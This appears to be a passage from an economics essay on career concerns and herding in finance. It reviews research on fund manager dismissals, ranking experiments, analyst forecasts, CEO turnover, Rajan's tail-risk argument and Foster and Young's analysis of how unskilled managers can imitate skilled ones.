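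Avery and Chevalier's model implies the opposite, that beginners copy more than veterans. Evidence from fund managers in the technology bubble of the late 1990s does not settle the question. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel (2008) found that around the peak, younger managers held more technology stock than older ones, relative to the benchmarks for their type of fund. They were bolder, as Prendergast and Stole would predict, but they also chased trends, which looks more like following the market than exaggerating a private opinion. Greenwood and Nagel were also testing whether inexperience helps to create bubbles, not whether young managers were trying to impress others.

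Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, explains why average managers may keep to the standard method while the best and the worst try new ones. Peer comparison filters out shared luck well only among managers who use the same method, so evaluators judge anyone who tries a new one less accurately. Most managers may therefore avoid a new method even if it is better, with at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of success.

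Suppose a board dismisses any manager whose measured ability is below 40. Luck typically distorts the measurement by 15 points, but comparing the manager with peers who use the same method reduces this to 5. A new method adds 2 points to results on average but leaves the distortion at 15. If luck follows a normal distribution, the chances of dismissal are roughly as follows.

| Manager's true ability | Standard method | New method |
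|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 2% | 21% |
| 35 | 84% | 58% |

The star can take the extra 2 points without worrying. The middling manager would take a serious risk for very little gain, and the weak manager's best hope is a favorable measurement error. This sketch assumes the board takes the measurement at face value. In Zwiebel's model, evaluators draw proper inferences about ability, and most managers may still refuse the better method.

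The second manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model copies to keep evaluators from finding out whether he is any good, whereas Zwiebel's middling manager conforms to help them find out. The standard method also becomes safer as more managers adopt it, because the benchmark gets more accurate.

### Gambling to catch up

In a tournament, rewards depend on rank, and most go to those at the top. The leading boat in a two-boat yacht race often copies each turn the other makes, because both then get much the same wind and the lead is safe. The boat behind would stay behind if it followed the same course, so it has to try another. A fund manager who is 5 points behind at mid-year is in a similar position, since copying the leader's portfolio would leave the manager still 5 points behind in December.

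Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996 that mutual funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the second half. Their managers may have been chasing bonuses, or they may have disliked being near the bottom. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel separated the two motives in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students.

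In the main experiment, 252 professionals divided their money between a safe asset and a risky one in each of eight rounds. The safe asset returned 1.5% a round, and the risky one averaged 3.6% with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice what they had. They started with 90 euros, and each had a one-in-five chance of receiving their final amount in cash. One group saw no information about others. A second saw an anonymous league table of six people after every round, but it didn't affect their pay. In the third, pay depended on rank, with the top three sharing the money and the bottom three getting nothing.

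The league table led the professionals who were behind to take more risk. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021), in *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, used the same data and found that professionals put about 5 percentage points more of their wealth into the risky asset for each place further down the table, so those in last place put in about 25 points more than those in first. That difference adds roughly 4 points to the standard deviation of each round's return and half a point to the average return.

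The average professional took slightly more risk with the table than without it, 104% of wealth compared with 97%, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier version with 204 professionals, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), reported a significant rise in the average, which the larger sample did not confirm. The larger sample did confirm the gap in risk-taking between those in front and those behind. When money depended on rank, average risk-taking rose, again mainly because of those who were behind.

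Students ignored the anonymous table, and gambled to catch up only when rank affected their pay. Lindner and colleagues later found that students also took more risk when the experimenters promised to name the winner of each group publicly at the end. With that promise, students who saw no league table invested about 92% of their wealth in the risky asset, compared with 74% when no announcement was promised. A promise to name the loser raised the figure to about 83%, but that rise was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Public announcements did not increase the professionals' risk-taking, perhaps because the league table alone already affected them strongly.

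In *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020), professionals who were behind in a ranking took more risk for their clients, much as they did for themselves. Some of the 805 professionals invested for real clients, who had agreed in writing to bear any losses. A computer assigned starting ranks at random, so a low rank did not reflect a lack of skill. The professionals chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with the same average payoff that offered a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. A win moved them up two places in the ranking, and a loss moved them down four. The effect may depend on how people reached their rank. In *Skill, effort, luck* (Krull, Pelster and Steinorth, 2024), the gap in risk-taking between last and first place was largest, at about 18 percentage points, when rank reflected skill or effort.

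Participants in the main experiment could not lose their jobs, and they could not copy each other's portfolios because the league table showed only wealth and rank. The experiment is good evidence that being behind makes professionals gamble, but it provides little evidence of what they would do if a failed gamble could end their careers.

### What tips the balance

Field data suggest that the threat of dismissal strongly affects how much risk managers take. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, found that when mutual fund managers had more reason to worry about their jobs than their bonuses, those behind at mid-year tended to reduce risk relative to the leaders. In rising markets, when dismissal seemed unlikely, those behind took more risk to win back their bonuses, according to a Les Echos (2008) report on the same research.

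The size of the prize matters too. A manager who is behind at mid-year might face a 5% chance of dismissal and no chance of first place by staying with the crowd, or a 30% chance of dismissal and a 20% chance of first place by gambling. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 1.25 times as much as the job. One year's bonus would rarely be enough, but many new clients or control of a market might be. If the manager is likely to lose the job anyway, even a small prize is enough.

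Managers at the two ends of the ranking therefore have the most reason to differ from the rest. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports a roughly U-shaped pattern in a large sample of mutual fund managers, in which those well ahead of their peers or well behind them were more likely to increase risk. At any given level of performance, managers in greater danger of dismissal took less risk. The two results are compatible if, for managers who are far behind, the potential gain from catching up outweighs the fear of losing their jobs.

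Copying also requires something to copy, such as an index, a standard method or a market leader whose choices are public. If peers keep their choices secret, a worried manager can still choose low-risk options but may not know how to conform.

Managers who are compared with their peers therefore tend to copy each other when they fear dismissal, the prizes are modest and everyone can see what the normal choice is. They tend to choose differently when first place is worth a great deal and those behind have little to lose. But a manager who is behind can also copy their peers and still differ from them, by borrowing money to buy more of what everyone else owns. If those investments rise, the fund moves up the ranking, and if they fall, the manager can at least point out that the others lost money too.

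## Evidence that careers punish standing out

The excuse that everyone else lost money too helps a manager only if employers and clients accept it. One way to test whether they do is to compare two managers who lost the same amount, one holding what everyone else held and the other holding something different, and see which of them kept the job. Chevalier and Ellison came close to this comparison using data on American mutual fund managers from the early 1990s.

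### Which fund managers lost their jobs

They followed 453 people who had sole charge of a growth fund or a growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted each manager once for every fund and year, which gave 1,320 cases. In 242 of these, the manager was no longer running the fund a year later, sometimes because the fund had closed.

Chevalier and Ellison inferred firings from where each manager went next, because the data did not record them. They counted a departure as a termination if the manager disappeared from the database of the fund-rating company Morningstar (98 departures) or reappeared in charge of less money (106). They counted the other 38 departures as promotions because those managers reappeared in charge of more money. About 15.5% of all cases in the sample ended in termination.

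Few of the managers who disappeared seem to have retired or left for better jobs at hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors. Only 4 of the 98 were over 60, and press reports from the time suggest that few mutual fund managers were moving to hedge funds. The managers who disappeared had also trailed similar funds by an average of 2.5 percentage points in their last year, whereas the promoted managers had beaten similar funds by 1.5.

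Poor returns raise the risk of job loss more for young fund managers than for older ones. Chevalier and Ellison compared each fund's return with what its exposure to the stock market would predict. A manager of average age, about 44, whose fund fell 10 percentage points short was about 7 percentage points more likely to lose the job. For a manager ten years younger with the same shortfall, the increase was about 14 points.

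Bad results also hurt managers under 45 more than good results helped them. Each point below the market added about 1.7 points to the probability of termination, while each point above it removed only 0.3. If a young manager makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 5 points, losing adds about 8.6 points to the risk of termination and winning removes about 1.6, so the bet raises the risk by 3.5 points on average. Older managers faced no clear asymmetry of this kind.

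### The penalty for an unusual portfolio

A young manager therefore had a reason to stay close to the market even if employers looked only at results. To test whether employers also cared how a manager got those results, Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund's mix of ten industry sectors differed from the average for its type. They squared the gap in each sector, added up the squares and took the square root. A fund with 14 percentage points more than average in technology and 14 less in utilities would score about 0.20, the sample average. With gaps of 22 points it would score 0.31, one standard deviation above the average.

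They built similar measures for two other kinds of boldness: unusual exposure to the overall market, and an unusual amount of fund-specific risk, meaning swings in the fund's return that the market does not explain. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of termination for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, among managers with the same results.

| Manager | Unusual sector mix | Unusual fund-specific risk | Unusual market exposure |
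|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only the 4.5 and 5.5 for younger managers and the 2.7 for older ones are statistically significant, and all three are for managers who had trailed the market. An increase of 4.5 points is large when the average probability is 15.5%, so this is good evidence that trailing the market was more dangerous for managers who had invested unconventionally.

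The evidence that employers punished managers for unconventional success is much weaker. Even if being unconventional did raise a successful 35-year-old's risk of dismissal by 2 percentage points, trailing the market by 5 points would have raised a conventional manager's risk far more at the same age.

Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund, may have been punished for standing out. In 1995 the press criticised him for concentrating on technology stocks, although he beat 80% of growth funds that year. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by 6 points and left. The New York Times thought he was harmed more by how he fell behind than by the fact that he did.

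Vinik's case also fits another explanation. A company that sells a growth fund has more or less promised its customers a certain kind of portfolio, and they may be upset if the manager buys something else. The company could punish the manager for breaking that promise without concluding anything about his ability. Standing out would still hurt the manager's career, but for a different reason than in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

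Fund companies may also fire managers to please investors. In one of Chevalier and Ellison's estimates, investors withdrew roughly half as much money after a bad year if the fund had changed its manager. A company might therefore replace an unlucky manager even if it did not believe that anyone can pick stocks well.

Young managers held more conventional portfolios. In data for 1992 to 1995, a manager ten years younger than average had a sector mix about 11% closer to the norm, and was 11 to 12% closer on the other two measures. Age wasn't the main influence, since age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only 8 to 10% of the variation in these measures.

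The chance of promotion gave young managers some reason to choose an unusual sector mix. A 35-year-old who beat the market was 1.9 percentage points more likely to be promoted if the mix was one standard deviation more unusual. For a manager with an even chance of beating the market, the more unusual mix would raise the probability of termination by about 3.3 points and the probability of promotion by about 0.9 points. The promotion estimate is rough because the data include only 38 promotions.

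The study cannot show that young managers copied others against their own judgement, because nobody observed what they privately believed. They might have held the usual sectors because they had no good reason to prefer others. Because the study compares managers within the same year, it shows how employers treated those who differed from their peers but provides little evidence of how they treated losses shared by the whole industry.

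### Stock analysts

Stock analysts make a useful comparison because they have not promised customers a particular style. All the analysts who follow a company try to predict the same earnings figure, which the company later publishes. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when those forecasts were no less accurate.

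An earlier version of the paper, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus and tended to publish first. Younger analysts could therefore copy earlier forecasts to protect their reputations, but they may instead have been learning from them.

Analysts' careers depended on the direction in which they departed from the consensus, as well as on how far. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to move up. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. An employer who rewards optimism about shares it is selling probably has motives besides identifying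 able analysts.

### When older managers become the cautious ones

Young people don't conform more than older people in every field where employers learn from results, though we would expect them to if they conform because employers are still making up their minds about them.

Chung (2017), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, compared mutual fund managers before and after 2000. In the earlier period, poor results put inexperienced managers' jobs at greater risk than experienced managers' jobs, as Chevalier and Ellison had found. After 2000, managers' jobs depended more on recent results, and the increase was mainly among experienced managers. The share of managers who lost their jobs in a year rose from 10% in 1992 to 27% in 2013. Managers also took less risk after 2000, and experienced managers now took less than inexperienced ones.

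The rewards for success also shrank. Before 2000, a manager in the top fifth who moved up by one percentile attracted new money worth about 2.2% of the fund, compared with 1.3% afterwards. But this decline was about the same for experienced and inexperienced managers, so the change in who risked dismissal better explains why the two groups swapped places.

In 2010, Nicole Boyson found a similar reversal among hedge fund managers. Senior managers stayed closer to their peers than junior ones did, and the funds of those who strayed were more likely to fail.

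These findings count against the idea that youth itself makes people conform. They don't refute the broader idea that people conform when they could lose their jobs for standing out, because the people at risk of losing their jobs may be young in one period and old in another. A model in which employers learn about ability can produce either pattern. Beginners are vulnerable because, as in Holmström's model, new results change an employer's opinion of them most. But an employer may keep a mediocre beginner for a while in case they turn out to be good, and has no such reason to keep a mediocre veteran.

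Because the theory can fit both patterns, age alone is a poor test of it. Chung ran a better test by measuring separately which managers were at risk of dismissal, and found that those managers were the cautious ones. But the comparison covers only two periods, and much else about the industry changed between them, including the growth of index funds. Chung also studied how much risk managers took, not whether they copied each other, and a manager can make a fund safer without looking at what anyone else is doing.

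### Young managers in the technology bubble

The technology bubble is harder for the theory to explain. Greenwood and Nagel found that managers aged 35 or under held slightly less technology stock than similar funds at the start of 1998, but were heavily invested in it around the peak in March 2000. Nobody has shown that these managers were safe from dismissal, so the explanation that works for Chung's later period may not apply here.

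Young managers stood out mainly in how much technology stock they owned. They had not become bold in general. As in the early 1990s, their funds' returns stayed somewhat closer to those of similar funds than older managers' returns did. If they had simply wanted to gamble, they could also have held fewer stocks or bet on unfashionable companies.

Clients rewarded young managers for buying technology stocks. Between the end of 1997 and March 2000, the average fund run by a young manager more than quadrupled in size, partly because its shares rose and partly because clients put in new money. Young managers' funds took in about $30 billion more than they would have if they had grown at the same rate as similar funds. When technology stocks collapsed, clients did not withdraw unusually large amounts from these funds, although their results were by then worse than their peers'. Over the whole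 period, young managers performed about as well as older ones, so they don't seem to have had special skill at picking technology companies.

These managers stood out from their direct competitors, but hardly from the investing public, which was enthusiastic about the same stocks. A manager answers to several evaluators, who may disagree about what is normal, and here the clients' view may have mattered more than the employer's. Greenwood and Nagel preferred the simpler explanation that people who had never lived through a crash expected recent gains to continue.

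They could not find out what happened to the young managers' careers, because by then a fair number of successful managers were leaving for hedge funds and looked the same in the data as managers who had lost their jobs. Any later study that counts managers as dismissed when they disappear from the data has this problem, which was probably much smaller in the early 1990s.

### Whether funds that copy are less skilled

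Hao Jiang and Michela Verardo reported in 2018 that mutual funds that tended to follow other institutions' trades earned over 2 percentage points less a year than funds that tended to trade against them. The second group also made better choices among shares that institutions seldom traded, which suggests that its managers were more skilled, and not just that popular shares had become too expensive.

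The finding could equally mean that weak managers copy to hide their weakness or that they copy because they have little information of their own, and results alone can't distinguish the two. Copying for lack of information would be sensible and might even help their clients.

The penalty for standing out looks rather odd if the funds that go against the crowd are better on average, because an employer who punishes unusual portfolios will then drive away some of its best people. One possible explanation is that employers mostly punish managers who stood out and then did badly, as in Chevalier and Ellison's data. Those managers may well be worse than the average conformist, even if managers who stand out are better as a group.

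### Judging forecasters in the laboratory

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) ran a laboratory experiment with 94 participants, each of whom was a reporter or an evaluator throughout. The computer drew a ball with a core and a shell, each blue or orange. The reporter saw only the shell and had to tell the evaluator what it suggested about the core.

The ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the first, informative urn, the shell always matched the core, and in the second it matched half the time. Neither participant knew which urn the ball had come from. The evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and so had an incentive to appear well informed.

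The share of cores that were blue was 60% in some rounds and 80% in others, and both participants knew which. Reporters had to report a blue shell as blue. Before seeing the shell, they chose whether they would report an orange one truthfully or say it was blue.

Suppose 80% of cores are blue and the shell is orange. The core still has a 57% chance of being blue, because the shell may be meaningless, so a reporter who wants to look well informed should say blue. If only 60% of cores are blue, an orange shell lowers the chance of a blue core to 33%, and honest reporting is in the reporter's interest as long as the evaluator trusts the report.

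Once they had some experience, reporters planned to misreport an orange shell 63% of the time when 80% of cores were blue and 51% of the time when 60% were. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters often misreported even when honesty could have benefited them. About 41% misreported most of the time in both conditions and 30% were mostly honest in both, while only 15% switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory predicts.

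The next table shows the evaluators' average estimate of the probability, in percent, that the reporter had drawn from the informative urn. Blue was always the conventional report because most cores were blue.

| Report and outcome | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and right | 54 | 56 |
| Conventional and wrong | 35 | 30 |
| Unconventional and right | 59 | 59 |
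| Unconventional and wrong | 15 | 17 |

A conventional mistake did much less damage than an unconventional one. The difference was justified, because nobody could report orange without having seen an orange shell. A wrong orange report therefore proved that the shell had been meaningless, and the evaluators' estimate should have fallen to zero. A wrong blue report might have come from a reporter who had a good signal and hid it. Being unconventional and right brought the best outcome, but when 80% of cores were blue, it was too unlikely to make honesty worthwhile. Given the evaluators' actual estimates, a reporter with an orange shell could expect 45 from saying blue and 35 from telling the truth.

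The evaluators did make one clear mistake. Reporters misreported more often when 80% of cores were blue, so a blue report contained less information in those rounds. Evaluators should therefore have reacted less to whether it proved right, but they reacted more. Given the actual rate of misreporting, a wrong blue report should have left the estimate at 44%, but evaluators put it at 30%. They seem to have mistaken accuracy for honesty, and so trusted reporters more in those rounds despite the more frequent misreporting.

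The evaluators judged conventional mistakes so harshly that they weakened the incentive to make them. Misreporting still gave reporters an advantage of 10 points, but it would have been about 22 if the evaluators had correctly understood the reporters' behaviour. Theories of reputational herding usually assume that evaluators have this understanding, so they imply a stronger incentive to conform than there was in this experiment.

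In another version, a computer judged the reports and treated all of them as honest. The share of honest plans rose from 49% to about two-thirds when 60% of cores were blue, but did not change noticeably when 80% were. Meloso and colleagues concluded that reporters are more honest when the outcome is uncertain and the evaluator trusts them, and that this trust is fragile.

This experiment shows more cleanly than market data can how people behave when they know someone will judge their ability. But each evaluator judged a single reporter, who had no peers to copy or share the blame with. The known number of blue cores determined the conventional answer. In a market, earlier managers' choices could do the same by making one outcome look more likely, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the theory.

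### Whether evaluators forgive a shared loss

The evidence so far concerns people who differed from their peers. The theory also depends on evaluators being more lenient when everyone fails, and researchers have tested this most directly with chief executives. A board that followed Holmström's advice on peer comparison would subtract the industry's losses from the company's before deciding whether its chief executive had done badly.

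Boards do not fully discount industry performance when they judge a chief executive. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009, and reported in 2015 that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the whole industry had done badly. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th roughly doubled the probability of a forced departure.

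Differences between the years in Chevalier and Ellison's data weakly support the same conclusion. Fund managers were most likely to lose their jobs in 1994, the worst of the three years for the industry, and least likely in 1993, the best.

These results rule out complete forgiveness of shared losses, but blame sharing only requires that boards punish shared losses less than a company's own. For example, if a loss specific to the company added 6 percentage points to the probability of dismissal and an equal industry-wide loss added 2, the board would be dismissing some people for events beyond their control. A chief executive who had to lose money would still much prefer to lose it when the rest of the industry did. Testing the premise therefore requires comparing the two penalties, not just finding that the penalty for shared losses is above zero.

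It is also unclear why boards behave like this. They may be blaming the chief executive for bad luck. They may have learned something during the slump that was hidden in good times, such as how poorly the chief executive handles a crisis. Or they may hold the chief executive partly responsible for exposing the company to the same danger as its rivals, in which case they are correcting the main weakness of peer comparison.

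How much failure harms a career also depends on how easily the person can find another job. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers’ Outside Options and Financial Risk*, studied bankers who arrange large corporate loans. They estimated each bank's outside options (its staff's chances of finding work elsewhere) from recent hiring at other financial firms where those staff had former colleagues.

Bankers were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave within two years if a loan they had signed turned out badly, measured by a downgrade of the borrower's bonds by a rating agency. This gap shrank by about 8 points when outside options were one standard deviation better. These estimates come from a small sample of 499 loans. In a larger sample of 806, without controls for the banks' finances, the gap was about 4 points and could have been due to chance.

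The gap narrowed mostly because more bankers with sound loans left. According to the same estimates, better outside options raised departures by about 6 points among these bankers and lowered them by about 2 points among bankers whose loans went bad. The data also don't record whether the bank wanted a banker to leave, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that banks had become more forgiving.

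Kecht and Schneider found a similar pattern in about 140,000 career histories of financial advisers, looking at misconduct instead of bad loans. Misconduct raised the probability of leaving the firm by 44 percentage points in ordinary conditions and by 36 when outside options were one standard deviation better. When outside options were better, misconduct also did less to prevent advisers who left from finding work at another firm.

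Bankers seem to have responded to better outside options by taking more risk. They made more loans to risky borrowers without noticeably increasing the interest margin, and the effect was strongest among young bankers, who changed jobs more often. Young bankers who could easily leave behaved quite differently from the cautious young fund managers of the early 1990s. This is another reason to consider how much people have to lose from dismissal instead of how young they are.

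The study didn't look at whether other bankers' loans had also failed, so it cannot show that bankers are punished less when they fail together. Its findings even suggest that failing together could be worse, because banks that lose money at the same time are likely to stop hiring, which leaves bankers who are out of work with few places to go. On the other hand, Kecht and Schneider cite research finding that bankers associated with mortgage securities suffered little career penalty after the 2008 crisis. Bankers also choose their loans years before the losses arrive, often while other banks are still hiring and dismissal looks like a small risk.

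## Why comparison with peers favours hidden tail risk

A risk that seldom produces losses can go unnoticed through many reviews. Comparison with peers makes such a risk attractive because, until the loss comes, a manager who takes it looks better than those who don't.

Suppose a strategy beats the safe alternative by 2 percentage points in 95% of years and falls 50 points behind it in the other 5%. The good years add 1.9 points to the average and the bad ones take away 2.5, so clients lose an average of 0.6 points a year. With compounding, a fund needs about 35 good years to make up for one bad one. Yet a three-year review has an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of containing no bad years, in which case a manager who avoids the strategy looks worse every year than one who uses it. The chance is 77% for a five-year review and still 60% for a ten-year one. Checking how much each fund's results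 fluctuate wouldn't help the evaluator, because in ordinary years the strategy earns a steady 2 points more.

The danger to a manager's career depends on what other managers do. Suppose nine of ten managers make the same choice about whether to use a strategy with hidden tail risk. The same disaster hits everyone who uses the strategy, and clients dismiss any manager who falls at least 6 points behind the others over three years.

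| The tenth manager | Gap to the others, ordinary year | Gap to the others, disaster year | Chance of dismissal within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strategy, others abstain | +2 | −50 | 14% |
| Abstains, others abstain | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Uses the strategy, others use it | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Abstains, others use it | −2 | +50 | 86% |

When every manager uses the strategy, a disaster costs clients 50 points but leaves no manager looking worse than their peers. A manager who alone avoids the strategy would look brilliant in a disaster year, but will probably lose the job before one comes.

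Real evaluators don't forgive shared losses this completely, as the evidence on chief executives showed. But if clients dismissed every manager who took part in a disaster, a manager who used the strategy along with everyone else would face a 14% risk of dismissal over three years, while one who abstained would still face an 86% risk. Blame sharing makes the strategy safer for a manager, but disasters are so rare that the strategy can be the safer choice even without it.

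In this example, a manager who cares only about keeping the job does whatever the other nine do. That can keep a whole profession out of the strategy as easily as in it, so something other than job security has to attract the first managers.

### Rajan's argument

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, argued that the way the finance industry paid its managers encouraged them to take tail risk. He was speaking at the annual Jackson Hole symposium for central bankers, which that year celebrated Alan Greenspan's long chairmanship of the Federal Reserve.

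Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, began with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s. They earned largely fixed salaries and faced little competition, but depositors might run if they seemed incompetent. They had a lot to lose from a bad risk and little to gain from a good one, so they were extremely conservative. Deregulation and new technology then moved much of people's savings to mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. Fund managers needed a reason to search for good investments, so their pay came to depend on their returns, especially relative to competitors.

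Clients strengthened the effect by moving money quickly into funds that had done well but slowly out of funds that had done badly. Suppose a fund of $100 million charges 1% a year, and a good year attracts $40 million of new money while a bad year drives away $10 million. A bet with even odds of a good or a bad year then raises the manager's expected fee by 15%, even if the bet earns clients nothing on average. Rajan thought the temptation was greatest for managers of small, young funds, who had little future income to lose if the fund collapsed.

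Managers who take obvious risks get little credit for the extra return, because clients can compare them with funds that take similar risks. This gives managers a reason to look for risks that clients can't see. Rajan's example was selling guarantees against a borrower's default. A fund that does this collects a premium every year and appears to take no risk until a borrower defaults. By 2005, a number of insurance companies and pension funds were selling these guarantees.

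Rajan gave two examples of hidden risks that had come to light. In 1994, several American money market funds, which clients treated as almost the same as cash, nearly fell below their intended value of $1 a share. They had been using risky derivatives to increase their returns, and the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates quickly. Parent companies had to rescue some of the funds. The other example was a group of hedge funds that bet on small price differences between bonds. Between 1990 and 1997, their worst monthly loss averaged 2.58%. After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, they lost 6.45% in September and 6.09% in October.

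Managers had a different incentive when they chose investments that clients could see. Rajan expected them to herd with their peers, because they would lose their jobs only if they severely underperformed, and herding protected them against that. Even managers who suspected that the shares in their benchmark were overpriced could hold them, because clients would excuse a loss if the benchmark fell too.

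A manager judged against peers might take hidden risks to outperform them while copying their visible choices. Rajan expected young, unproven managers to take more of the hidden risks and established managers to do more of the copying. The combination becomes more dangerous during a boom. As managers herd into an asset, its price rises further above what it is worth, which makes an abrupt fall both more likely and larger. Managers accept this tail risk, and may even sell guarantees against it, because they know that many of their peers would suffer too.

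Rajan thought low interest rates made this worse. A typical hedge fund charged 1% of assets plus 20% of any return above a minimum, which was often zero. If safe investments pay 6%, a manager who takes no risk earns 2.2% of the fund in fees. If they pay 1%, the same manager earns only 1.2% and has more reason to gamble.

He also asked why clients put up with this. One reason was that they could hardly punish a manager who had followed the herd into disaster, since the manager could blame "the collective crash" and find a job at another fund. Another was that existing clients gain when good short-term results attract new money, because the fund's costs are then spread over more people.

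Rajan reasoned mainly from incentives. He had evidence that clients chased returns and that banks had not become safer, but no direct evidence that managers were copying each other's hidden risks. He concluded that the changes might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown.

### The objections

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve and one of the two economists who formally responded, pointed out that individual investors could be taking more risk without making the whole system more fragile, since new financial products let people choose how much risk to bear and spread the rest (Kohn 2005, *Jackson Hole Conference*). Share prices had fallen unusually far between 2001 and 2003 and defaults had risen, yet lenders kept lending. He would also have expected asset prices to become more volatile if herding had become more important, but he saw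 no clear upward trend in volatility over 25 years.

The evidence on volatility is a poor guide to tail risk, however. The strategy in the example has a 28% chance of going 25 years without a disaster, with perfectly steady returns throughout. Rajan's paper had warned that an absence of volatility was not an absence of risk. The experience of 2001 to 2003 was a better argument, because the system had coped with a serious shock. Rajan answered that a shock to share prices might do less damage than a shock to credit, and that the system had not yet faced a large enough credit shock to test it.

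Kohn also objected to Rajan's account of incentives. Most fund managers work for large companies that expect to be in business for decades, and these companies would damage their reputations if they disguised risks to make quick profits. They should therefore choose pay schemes that discourage managers from doing so. Kohn doubted that governments could do better. In 1993 Congress changed the tax treatment of executive pay, which encouraged companies to pay in stock options, and some people blamed those options for later governance problems.

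Other participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier, and some were sceptical about regulating managers' incentives, according to *The Greenspan Era*, the Kansas City Fed's summary of the symposium (Kahn 2005). The economist Larry Summers called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" (quoted in Walker, *Raghuram Rajan*). Rajan thought these critics took him to be against financial innovation.

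He gave a fuller reply four years later in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009). He said that a company might want to survive, but a trader could still let it down if it was badly governed, and the company's interests could differ from society's. He added that pay schemes had begun to penalise risks that employers could measure, which may have pushed employees towards risks that employers couldn't measure. On this view, a company can have the long-term interests Kohn described and still reward the wrong people, because it struggles, as its clients do, to see tail risk.

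In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), Rajan also recalled a meeting of risk managers in late 2006 or early 2007 at which nobody seemed worried. One of them told him privately that anyone who had been worried had been fired. He remembered people from private firms at Jackson Hole telling central bankers that they could not stop themselves, because a firm that avoided the risks would "show no profits". This is one man's memory of a few conversations, but it is close to what the fourth row of the table describes.

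### How to imitate a skilled manager

Kohn expected employers to design pay schemes to deal with the problem. The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008) how hard this is when the employer or client sees only returns. They argued that a manager with no skill can imitate the record of a skilled one. Selling insurance against a disaster is a simple way to do it.

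Suppose an unskilled manager has a fund of $100 million in safe government bills and wants to appear to beat them by 4% a year. The manager picks an event that has a 1 in 26 chance of happening this year, and sells insurance that pays out $104 million if it does. The fair price is $4 million, so the fund now holds $104 million, ignoring interest on the bills, which is exactly enough to pay. The fund gains 4% if the event doesn't happen and loses everything if it does.

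The manager repeats this each year, and has a 68% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. If none occurs, the fund's record is identical to that of a skilled manager who really earns an extra 4% a year. Suppose 10 out of 100 managers are skilled and the other 90 all do this. After ten years, about 61 of the 90 will have perfect records, so a client who picks a manager with a perfect record has only a 14% chance of getting a skilled one.

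More impressive records are harder to fake. If bets are fairly priced, an unskilled manager's chance of multiplying clients' money by a given amount, relative to safe bills, is 1 divided by that amount. Such a manager can appear to double the money half the time, but can appear to multiply it by ten only one time in ten. However, a few extra percentage points a year for a few years is often enough to attract clients.

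The obvious remedies weaken the incentive less than one might hope:

- An employer could hold back all bonuses for ten years, or take them back if the fund collapses within that time. The imitator still has a 68% chance of keeping everything.
- The manager could be required to invest in the fund. But the bets are fairly priced, so on average this costs the manager nothing, while the fees on everyone else's money keep coming in. It deters only managers who dislike risk.
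- A contract could make the manager pay for losses. Few managers could repay $100 million.

A manager may also be able to cancel out a contract's intended effect by trading. For this reason, Farnsworth and colleagues found in *Portfolio Performance and Agency* that restrictions on what a manager can trade are essential. *The Hedge Fund Game* likewise concluded that, because of the nature of the derivatives market, neither an equity stake nor penalties for underperformance could fully solve the problem.

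In a later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, Foster and Young proved that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delayed bonuses and clawbacks would still leave room for gaming unless clients could also see the manager's positions and strategy. Foster and Young calculated that unskilled imitators could capture a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled managers, even under schemes with outright penalties.

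The proof shows what unskilled managers could do, but not how many of them do it. The Cato Institute (2007) took a more favourable view of hedge funds. Their managers usually earn no performance fee until they have recovered previous losses, and the fear of dismissal also restrains them. Both should discourage managers from taking risks that often lead to moderate losses. They are much weaker deterrents to a risk that will probably not cause a loss for ten years, and the rule about recovering losses has no effect once the fund no longer exists.

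### Staying out of technology shares

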